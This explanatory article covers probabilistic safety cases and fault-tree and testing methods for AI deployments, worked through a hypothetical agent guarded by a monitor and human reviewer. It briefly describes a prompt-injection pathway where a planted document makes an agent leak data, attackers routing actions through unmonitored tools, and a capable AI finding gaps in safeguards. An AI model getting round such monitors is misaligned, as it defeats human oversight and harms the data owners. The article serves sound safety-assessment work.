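# Probabilistic safety cases for deploying AI systems and the analysis of their uncertainty

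## What is a probabilistic safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A probabilistic safety case adds an estimate of how likely serious harm is and an account of how uncertain that estimate is. Engineers developed most of the methods for this in nuclear power and spaceflight, where they had to judge the odds of accidents that had never happened. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a new AI system has to make much the same kind of judgment.

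*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Writers on AI often borrow their definition from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" and ties it to a particular use of the system in a particular environment. A safety case for a chatbot that answers questions about train times therefore does not cover the same model once it can make payments.

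### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure that most safety cases for AI share. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software. A second AI model, the monitor, checks the agent's commands and blocks those it judges destructive. The company claims that the agent will not destroy customer data in this environment. Its evidence is a test in which staff planted 1,000 destructive commands and the monitor blocked 980. To get from this evidence to the claim, the company has to argue that only a command can destroy data, that every command passes through the monitor, and that the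 planted commands resemble the ones the agent might really issue. The last step is the weakest, and the test score is not evidence for or against it. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see that step and challenge it.

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected safety cases for AI to draw on mathematical arguments and facts about the developer's organisation as well as test scores. It also expected them to use negative evidence, such as the failure of a red team (people whose job is to attack the safeguards) to break anything. Negative evidence needs a supporting argument, because an unskilled or unmotivated red team will also fail.

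### Risk and its assessment

Twenty of the 1,000 planted commands got past the monitor, so the company cannot rule out harm. It can claim that the risk is low, but it then has to define risk.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

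R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep probability and consequence separate, and they reject the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000, yet hardly any company would treat them alike. An analyst can show both probability and consequence by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting with the most severe. The result is a risk curve, which gives the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

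They also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make a related complaint that AI developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. A high score on a hacking benchmark is evidence of a hazard, but the risk also depends on who has access to the model, what it can reach and what defenses are in place.

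Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) systematically estimates what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The first full-scope use of PRA was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's history of the study, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed its team of about 60 people for three years.

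The team had to estimate the risk because it could not measure it. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. This proved little, because reactors that melt down on average once in 200 reactor-years would still run that long without a meltdown more than a third of the time.

So Rasmussen's team broke the accident down into smaller events. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safety system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. Pumps and valves break, and operators make mistakes, often enough that there were records of these smaller failures. The team combined the trees with these records to estimate the probability of core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per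 year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction, a range that later reviewers thought too narrow.

### A number in the claim, or a number about the claim

A probability can appear in a safety case as part of the company's claim, or as a measure of how strongly someone believes that claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls these internal and external assessment.

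In an internal assessment, the company might claim that the agent, with its safeguards in place, has a yearly chance below one in 1,000 of destroying customer data. The evidence then has to concern failure rates, and the argument has to derive the final figure from those rates step by step. Some nuclear safety cases work like this.

In an external assessment, the claim contains no number. For example, it might be that the agent will not destroy customer data, and an assessor might say, "I am 95% confident that this is true." Bloomfield and Rushby treat such a figure as a subjective judgment, though assessors can combine it with measurements such as a run of tests without failures.

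A company can use both. For example, it might be 95% confident that the yearly chance of harm is below one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a combination is plausible, but it is easy to mistake the one in 1,000 for the overall risk. The remaining 5% doubt is fifty times as large, and the statement leaves open how high the chance of harm would be if the claim were false.

Some safety engineers would rather not use numbers to express confidence, because numbers suggest more precision than anyone has. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a strong example for their view. Engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but management relied on quantitative estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the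 confusion contributed to the disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby use both cases and favour careful quantification, in addition to scrutiny of the argument's logic. The main lesson of the shuttle case seems to be that an estimate should come with an honest statement of its uncertainty.

### Chance and ignorance

The uncertainty in a probabilistic safety case comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in what happens, which remains even if we know the probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the probabilities or the model, and evidence can reduce it.

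Suppose the agent issues 50 destructive commands in a year, and the company's monitor has exactly a 2% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. On average, it misses one a year. The chance that it misses none in a given year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and the chance that it misses two or more is about 26%. Nobody can predict which kind of year the company will have. This uncertainty is called aleatory, and more testing would not reduce it because the 2% is already exact.

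The company knows the 2% miss rate only from its test. Twenty misses in 1,000 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1% for the true rate. If staff had planted only 100 commands and seen two misses, the estimate would still have been 2%, but the interval would have run from about 0.2% to 7%. The chance of a year without a miss would then have been anywhere between roughly 90% and 3%. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a longer test would narrow it. There is also epistemic uncertainty about whether planted commands resemble real ones, which the interval does not account for and a longer test of the same kind would not reduce.

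The distinction affects where the company should spend its money. The company can learn more about the odds by testing, but it can change them only with a better monitor or an agent that issues fewer destructive commands.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two by calling the miss rate a "frequency", which repeated trials could in principle measure, and reserving "probability" for a person's state of knowledge about it. They argue that a single risk curve is not enough to express risk. They use a family of curves instead, one for each set of frequencies consistent with the evidence, and the spread between the curves shows how uncertain the analyst is about the frequencies. A single curve would combine this uncertainty with the randomness that the frequencies describe, and a reader could not separate them. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for this level of detail in high-stakes decisions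 about AI, where they think most of the uncertainty is epistemic.

### What a risk model adds to a safety case

A PRA produces a risk model, which is a set of scenarios with their probabilities and harms. A safety case must also include an argument that the system is safe enough. Rasmussen's team did not make that argument. They compared reactor accidents with fires, dam failures and plane crashes, but left the judgment of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

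Touzet and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, a safety case without a proper risk model behind it. Someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would credibly show a system is safe, while a risk modeller tries to trace how hazards could lead to harm. A safety-case author will sometimes replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, which helps the argument but makes it a poor description of how harm would occur. Touzet and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

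Touzet and colleagues conclude that safety cases should use risk models, not replace them. For instance, if a developer claims to have identified and estimated all the key hazards, the risk model is part of the evidence. Other parts of the case may rest on tests, formal proofs or compliance with standards.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from the tradition of safety engineering, argue that safety cases were always supposed to work this way. In their view, risk management underpins a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement, and without it the result is "paper safety", a bureaucratic rubber stamp. They criticise AI researchers for mostly waiting until a model is finished and then arguing that it shows no dangerous behaviour. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because Touzet and colleagues' criticism applies to many of the safety cases that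 AI researchers have sketched so far but has much less force against one backed by a thorough risk assessment. In that kind of safety case, the risk model supplies the figure, and whoever writes the safety case has to defend both the figure and the decision to accept it.

### Why AI is a hard case

Before the reactor study began, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), had doubts about the approach. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes his concerns that analysts could not be sure they had considered every failure mode, that their models matched how real accidents would unfold, or that they had adequate data on failure rates. These concerns also apply to AI, and most are more serious there.

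The reactor team admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents complete, but a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, so the team could concentrate on how the fuel might melt and how the radioactivity might escape. General-purpose AI has no comparable constraint to narrow the search. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical PRA assumes that analysts can specify failure modes in advance, and argue that this assumption fails for the most capable AI systems, which people use for almost anything in open-ended environments. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, whereas aircraft designers specify an aircraft's capabilities beforehand. Some failures, such as prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads), became apparent only in tests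 that resembled real use.

To account for scenarios that nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a row labelled "other" to the table of scenarios and estimating its probability. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because none of the unlisted scenarios has happened yet, or it would be on the list. This evidence is useful for a technology with decades of operation, but very weak for a model released last month. A company can still rule out some of the ways a model could cause harm by choosing where to deploy it. For example, an agent with no route to the payment system cannot empty it. This is a good reason to write safety cases about particular deployments rather than about models in general.

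AI systems also change too quickly for anyone to study them at length. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Fine-tuning or new tools can also change a system's behaviour. Nuclear reactors changed more slowly, yet Rasmussen's team still declined to multiply its result by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because reactors built over the following 25 years would differ from the ones it had examined. An AI system may differ within months from the one described in its safety case.

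Failure rates are also hard to estimate for AI systems. The reactor team had no record of meltdowns, but it did have records of pump failures. A company with a new AI monitor has no record of either catastrophes or the monitor's own failures, and the miss rate of last year's monitor may not apply to this year's. Touzet and colleagues suggest estimating the missing rates with structured expert judgment and updating them as test results come in. Researchers do not yet agree on how to do this well. In 2024, AISI thought that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, still found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

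A monitor's owner can attack it a thousand times in an afternoon without endangering anyone, which isn't possible with a reactor's cooling system. These tests can replace some of the missing historical data, but they measure how often one safeguard fails, and the harm that matters usually requires several failures together. To use them, an analyst first has to break the harm down into the failures that would cause it.

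## How is a fault tree for an AI deployment built and calculated?

A fault tree for an AI deployment starts from the harm. Once each failure in the tree has a probability, the analyst can calculate how likely the harm is. Engineers first used the method in 1961, on a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). The arithmetic is easy for a small tree, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to include.

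Suppose a company's AI agent attempts a harmful action, such as deleting customer data, twice a year on average. A monitor and a human reviewer each check the agent's actions before they run, and either can block one. The monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer misses 20%. Each harmful action also has a 1% chance of running through a tool connected to neither of them. If a harmful action runs, the company tries to restore the data from backups, which fails 5% of the time. These figures are made up, and this monitor is much worse than the one described earlier.

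### Fixing the deployment and the period

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) divides fault tree analysis into eight steps. In the first five, before drawing the tree, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, the harm to analyse, the scope, the level of detail and the conventions for naming and modelling events. The scope includes the version of the design, the time period and the parts the analyst will assume to work. NASA calls a fault tree a "snapshot" of a system in one configuration.

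An AI agent's configuration includes its model, instructions, tools and permissions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence can become outdated when the model or its tools change. For example, if the company connects its agent to a new database, the 1% figure for unchecked tools may no longer hold.

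Failure rates also depend on the environment. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, meaning it misses at most one person in a million in the environment where the operator expects to use it. The rate could be quite different on a foggier line.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same risk can look large or small depending on the unit of counting. A chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm per conversation would cause harm about ten times a year if it held ten million conversations a year. The company in the example wants a yearly figure for one agent, so it can calculate the chance that a single attempt leads to harm and multiply it by the number of attempts per year.

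### From the top event to the basic events

A fault tree's top event is the harm it analyses. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues warn in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. "The agent causes harm" would need a branch for every kind of harm, and "the agent deletes the invoices from March" would leave out nearly everything the company cares about. The company chooses "a harmful action by the agent destroys customer data for good".

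NASA advises the analyst to "think small" next, by looking for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event without jumping ahead to root causes. Gates join these causes to the event. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. The analyst repeats this process for each cause until only basic events remain, which are the failures the analyst assigns probabilities to directly.

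In the example, the data is gone for good if the harmful action runs and recovery fails. The action runs if both checks miss it or if it uses an unconnected tool. This gives the following tree:

- Customer data is gone for good (AND)
  - Recovery fails: R = 0.05
  - The harmful action runs (OR)
    - Both checks miss it (AND)
      - The monitor misses it: M = 0.1
      - The reviewer misses it: H = 0.2
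    - It uses a tool connected to neither check: L = 0.01

An analyst who began by listing the company's safeguards would have found M, H and R but could easily have overlooked L, because in that case the monitor and the reviewer never see the action and so make no mistake. Asking how a harmful action could run makes L easier to spot.

NASA recommends extending a fault tree down to the level with the best failure data, and going further only for a reason, such as a decision about a subcomponent. The company could split M into "the monitor was offline" and "the monitor misjudged the action", but it would gain nothing if its tests measure the two together. It would have a good reason to split M if the monitor and the reviewer's screen ran on the same server, since a crash could then disable both.

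Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that this kind of decomposition works for AI. Analysts can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. This objection seems right for a fault tree of a model's inner workings, but it has less force against a fault tree of a deployment. There, the agent appears only as a source of harmful attempts and the monitor as a single basic event, and the company can measure how often the monitor fails without knowing why.

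### Finding the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. In the example, {M, L, R} is a cut set but is not minimal, because L and R are enough without M.

Jahanian describes a procedure called MOCUS that finds the minimal cut sets from the top down. The analyst writes down the top event and keeps replacing events with their causes. At an AND gate the causes go into the same set, and at an OR gate each cause gets a set of its own:

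1. {R, the action runs}
2. {R, both checks miss it} and {R, L}
3. {R, M, H} and {R, L}

The analyst then deletes any set that contains all of another set. Neither set here contains the other, so the minimal cut sets are {M, H, R} and {L, R}.

Before it has any numbers, the company can see from these two sets that no single failure would destroy the data. Recovery is in both sets, so it is the last defence whichever way the action gets through. The monitor and the reviewer are in only one, so improving them would not reduce the risk from the unconnected tool.

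### Calculating the probability

If events are independent, the probability of an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. For an OR gate with two causes, the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the product, because the sum counts the cases where both occur twice. Working up the tree:

- Both checks miss the action: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- The action runs: 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298
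- The data is gone for good: 0.0298 × 0.05 = 0.00149

This is about one attempt in 670. With two attempts a year, the company should expect about 0.003 losses a year, or one about every 340 years.

Strictly, H should be the chance that the reviewer misses an action *given that the monitor has missed it*. Using the reviewer's overall miss rate assumes that the two fail independently, which may not be true. The other inputs are also uncertain.

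Large trees are harder to calculate, especially when the same basic event appears in several places, so analysts often work from the cut sets. The probability of {M, H, R} is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, and that of {L, R} is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Their sum, 0.0015, is slightly more than the exact answer because it counts twice the case where all four failures happen together. Subtracting that case's probability, 0.00001, gives 0.00149 again.

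This correction is the simplest case of the inclusion-exclusion formula, which subtracts the overlaps between pairs of cut sets, adds back the overlaps between triples, and so on. The formula needs only one correction for two cut sets, but it has over a million terms for 20. The plain sum, called the rare-event approximation, takes far less work. Jahanian shows that this sum is an upper bound, so it does not understate the risk in a tree made of AND and OR gates.

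The approximation is good only when failures are rare. If the monitor and the reviewer each missed 90% of harmful actions, half of all actions bypassed them and recovery always failed, the sum would be 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31, which is impossible for a probability. The true figure would be 0.905. Jahanian also gives a tighter bound, which takes out any event common to all the cut sets before combining the rest. In the original example that event is R:

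0.05 × [1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01)] = 0.00149

The bound is exact here because {M, H} and {L} have no event in common.

The yearly figure of 0.003 is an expected number of losses. When this number is small, it almost equals the probability of at least one loss, but the difference grows as the number rises. With 500 attempts a year, the company would expect 0.745 losses, while the chance of at least one would be about 53%. The yearly figure also applies to only one agent. A vendor that sold the same agent with the same safeguards to 1,000 companies should expect about three losses a year among its customers.

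### Working forwards: event trees and bowties

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, here from an attempted harmful action to its possible outcomes. The example has six paths:

| Path after an attempt | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Connected tool, monitor catches it | Blocked | 0.891 |
| Connected tool, monitor misses it, reviewer catches it | Blocked | 0.0792 |
| Connected tool, both miss it, recovery works | Data restored | 0.01881 |
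| Connected tool, both miss it, recovery fails | Data gone for good | 0.00099 |
| Unconnected tool, recovery works | Data restored | 0.0095 |
| Unconnected tool, recovery fails | Data gone for good | 0.0005 |

Only one path can happen at a time, so the analyst can simply add the paths' probabilities. The two paths that end in permanent loss add up to 0.00149, as before. The event tree also includes a milder outcome that the fault tree leaves out, in which the company loses data and then restores it. The company should expect this about once every 18 years, and even a temporary loss might matter a great deal to a hospital.

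Analysts of complex systems usually combine fault trees with event trees, using fault trees to get the probabilities for the event tree's branches, as Touzet and colleagues describe. An online text from the University of Idaho recommends a fault tree wherever the analyst can't get a branch's probability directly. NASA warns against mistaking a fault tree on its own for a full probabilistic risk assessment. Working backwards with a fault tree keeps the analysis on the harm that matters, but working forwards with an event tree is a better way to check for missed scenarios.

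A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a critical event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In the example, the critical event would be "the harmful action runs", which has a probability of 0.0298 per attempt and should happen about once every 17 years. The monitor and the reviewer are on the left because they prevent it, and recovery is on the right because it limits the damage. Touzet and colleagues sketch a much larger bowtie around people losing control of a powerful AI agent, with barriers such as red teaming and limits on computing power on the left and a coordinated international shutdown on the right.

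### Finding the harms to analyse

A fault tree covers one harm, and someone has to think of that harm first. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, largely for this earlier stage. Assessors go through four categories of "aspects" of an AI system and its setting:

- capabilities, or what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or biology;
- affordances, meaning the access, inputs and surroundings that allow it to act;
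- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

For each aspect, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from both incompetence and competence. For example, the company's agent might delete customer records because it misunderstood an instruction, or because it was told to free up storage and deleting them was an effective way to do so. Finally, they consider combinations of aspects, because knowledge of cybersecurity, for instance, is more dangerous in an agent that also has privileged access.

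They then trace pathways forwards from an aspect to the harm it could cause, and backwards from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an agent that can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The agent stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine query, and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Someone working backwards from the leak would ask what else could make the agent send the data, and might find routes that don't involve a document.

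If the company did this exercise, it would probably decide that it needs a second tree, with a data leak at the top. Every cut set for permanent deletion includes a failure of the backups, but backups don't protect against a leak.

The framework uses bands where a fault tree uses point values. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because precise probabilities would be spurious for events that have never happened. Assessors give each scenario one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. The company's 0.003 a year falls in level LL-6, between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and would stay there if it doubled or halved. A loss of $10 million to $200 million falls in the lowest severity level, "marginal but non-trivial".

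Bands are less useful for estimating total risk. When assessors find several scenarios for the same group of aspects, the framework reports the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. But if ten separate scenarios each have a probability of 0.003 a year, their total is about 0.03, which is one likelihood level higher, and the reported level would not change. The framework also tallies all the scenarios, so a careful reader could notice this. A safety case that claims a yearly chance of harm below some limit still needs the sum of the probabilities. Bands therefore seem best suited to deciding which pathways to model with a fault tree.

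Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that different assessors may not reach exactly the same estimates, and in 2025 their workbook was still in initial user testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a narrower approach. Analysts pick a few representative scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then use benchmarks to help estimate how much risk AI adds. Researchers have applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack risk. Cybersecurity is a good place to start because it has a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data on attackers.

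### What the tree leaves out

A fault tree has a fixed structure and fixed probabilities, and the calculation treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones. A real agent that is blocked might try another way. If it made up to ten attempts, each with a 3% chance of getting through, the chance that one got through would be 26%. Engineers have extended fault trees with gates for failures that must happen in a certain order, but the analyst still has to know the order beforehand.

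Touzet and colleagues point out that a phisher learns from 100 failed attempts before making the next one, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. In the company's tree, L is the chance that the agent happens to use the unconnected tool. An attacker who could steer the agent and knew about that tool would use it every time, so L would be 1 and the chance of permanent loss per attempt would be 0.05, about 34 times the original figure. The company should therefore calculate a separate figure for deliberate attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that a capable AI system could also discover and exploit such gaps without an attacker.

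Harm can also occur when every part works as designed. Suppose the reviewer approves a deletion because the summary on the screen is an hour old. Neither the reviewer nor the screen has failed in the usual sense, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts may miss the problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees, event trees and bowties, and also describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the control structure. The analyst maps who or what controls each process and asks how an unsafe instruction could arise. STPA doesn't produce a probability, but it can reveal events that belong in the fault tree.

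A "leak" term in a fault tree stands for the causes the tree omits, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row stands for unlisted scenarios. The term comes from work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic causes and effects. Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, defines the leak probability as the chance that an effect occurs when all its listed causes are absent, and treats the leak like any other cause. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) lists late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn as causes of an apple tree growing late in the season, and uses a base rate of 0.1 to cover all other causes.

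The analyst can add a leak to a fault tree as one more input to an OR gate, and the choice of gate matters a lot. Suppose the company allows a probability of 0.001 per attempt for causes it hasn't thought of. If these are unknown ways for a harmful action to get past the checks, the leak belongs under "the harmful action runs". Recovery still works 95% of the time, so the chance of permanent loss rises only from 0.00149 to 0.00154 per attempt. If they are unknown ways to destroy the data and the backups together, the leak belongs directly under the top event, and the chance rises to about 0.0025 per attempt, or 0.005 a year.

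The company has little evidence for the size of either leak, since it would expect only two attempts a year. But leaving a leak out sets it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

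## How can tests supply failure probabilities when there is no failure record?

A company that has never recorded a failure can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, because a long run of tests without a failure is evidence that failures are rare. For example, 299 independent trials without a failure support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a lower limit takes proportionally more trials, and the limit applies only to conditions like those of the test.

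The company in the example expects two harmful attempts a year, so it would need about 150 years to see 299 of them. Instead of waiting, it can give the agent tempting tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of its systems, and record what the agent does. Suppose it wants to check the fault tree's 1% value for L, the chance that a harmful action runs through a tool connected to neither the monitor nor the reviewer.

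### What a clean run shows

Suppose the agent makes 299 harmful attempts in the sandbox and none of them uses an unconnected tool. If L were 1%, each attempt would have a 99% chance of avoiding such tools, and the chance that all 299 did so would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A higher L would make this result even less likely. The company can therefore reject any L of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

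The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, and about 3 million to support a rate below one in a million.

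The 95% means that if L were 1% or more, a test of this length would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that L has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If L were 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean attempts would be only 22%, and even at 0.1% it would be 74%. If one attempt uses an unconnected tool, the company needs 473 attempts in total to support the same limit. The company should choose the length of the test in advance, because if it keeps extending the test until the result looks good, it will set its limit too low more than 5% of the time.

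The trials also have to be independent. If the 299 attempts came from 30 tasks with small changes in wording, the attempts within each task might all have the same result, and the company would have something closer to 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure probability.

For tests with some failures, statisticians often use the Clopper-Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The intervals given earlier for the monitor with the 2% miss rate are Clopper-Pearson intervals. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to harmful outputs.

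With no failures in n attempts, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The company would need 368 attempts without a failure to support a limit of 1%, because the interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. A company that claims only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that limit and use the rule of three. It should state which method it used.

### How much the prior matters

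To calculate the probability that L is below 1%, the company needs a prior, a probability distribution for L before the test. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes. After n trials without a failure, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the mean estimate of the failure rate falls from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + n).

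The table gives the result of 299 clean attempts for four priors. L has a 95% chance of being below the value in the last column, given the prior and the test.

| Prior | Average before the test | Average after | 95% limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.23% |

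Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and its limit almost matches the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common way to express ignorance, gives a limit about a third lower. A company might choose Beta(10, 90) if an older version of the agent had used unconnected tools in 10 of 100 attempts. That history would keep the limit well above 1% despite the clean run.

The Beta(1, 999) prior is optimistic. Its 95% limit was already 0.30% before the test, and the 299 trials lowered it only to 0.23%. A reviewer who saw only the final limit could easily mistake the prior's optimism for evidence from the test. The company should therefore report the limit under several priors and justify any strong one.

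It also has to decide which figure goes into the fault tree. The average under Beta(1, 1) is 0.33%, and using it would lower the chance of permanent loss from 0.00149 to 0.00116 per attempt. Using the 1% limit is more cautious, but a tree with an upper limit in every box can greatly overstate the risk.

A prior also lets the company predict future trials. Under Beta(1, 1), the chance that the next m trials are all clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 clean trials, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 300. If a chatbot caused no harm in 10,000 test conversations, it would have about a 1% chance of causing none in its first million conversations in use.

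### The limits of testing software

Software engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft in the early 1990s. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much testing could support such a figure. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, they found, the observer should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already watched the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

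In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would have to wait for one failure if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They should expect to wait more than a million years if they test a single copy, and 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

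Other evidence is of limited help. Suppose a developer's last ten products all met their reliability targets. For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, which leaves far too much doubt for an airliner. Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. In one data set Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time was 22 times the program's mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

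A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. This is a problem for developers who retrain a model after each failure, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to that failure. The safest course is to count only the failure-free trials run since the latest change.

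Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system may be testable to very high reliability if it rarely receives inputs in use but testers can run it quickly. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second. The company's safeguards fit it much better, because they face a harmful action only twice a year in use, but testers could send them one every second. At that rate, 3 million trials would take about 35 days.

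Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that cheap computing had already shifted the main doubts about testing ordinary software to whether the simulated environment was faithful and whether the program that marked the results was right. They also said that the limit on what tests can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and that some readers had wrongly assumed they had set a universal numerical limit. Some regulators do set a numerical limit. In 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

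For the company, then, running 3 million trials is easier than writing 3 million realistic and independent ones.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Language models can also fail rarely because they usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five models trained to refuse such requests. The queries contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They first took one answer to each query, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then took 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

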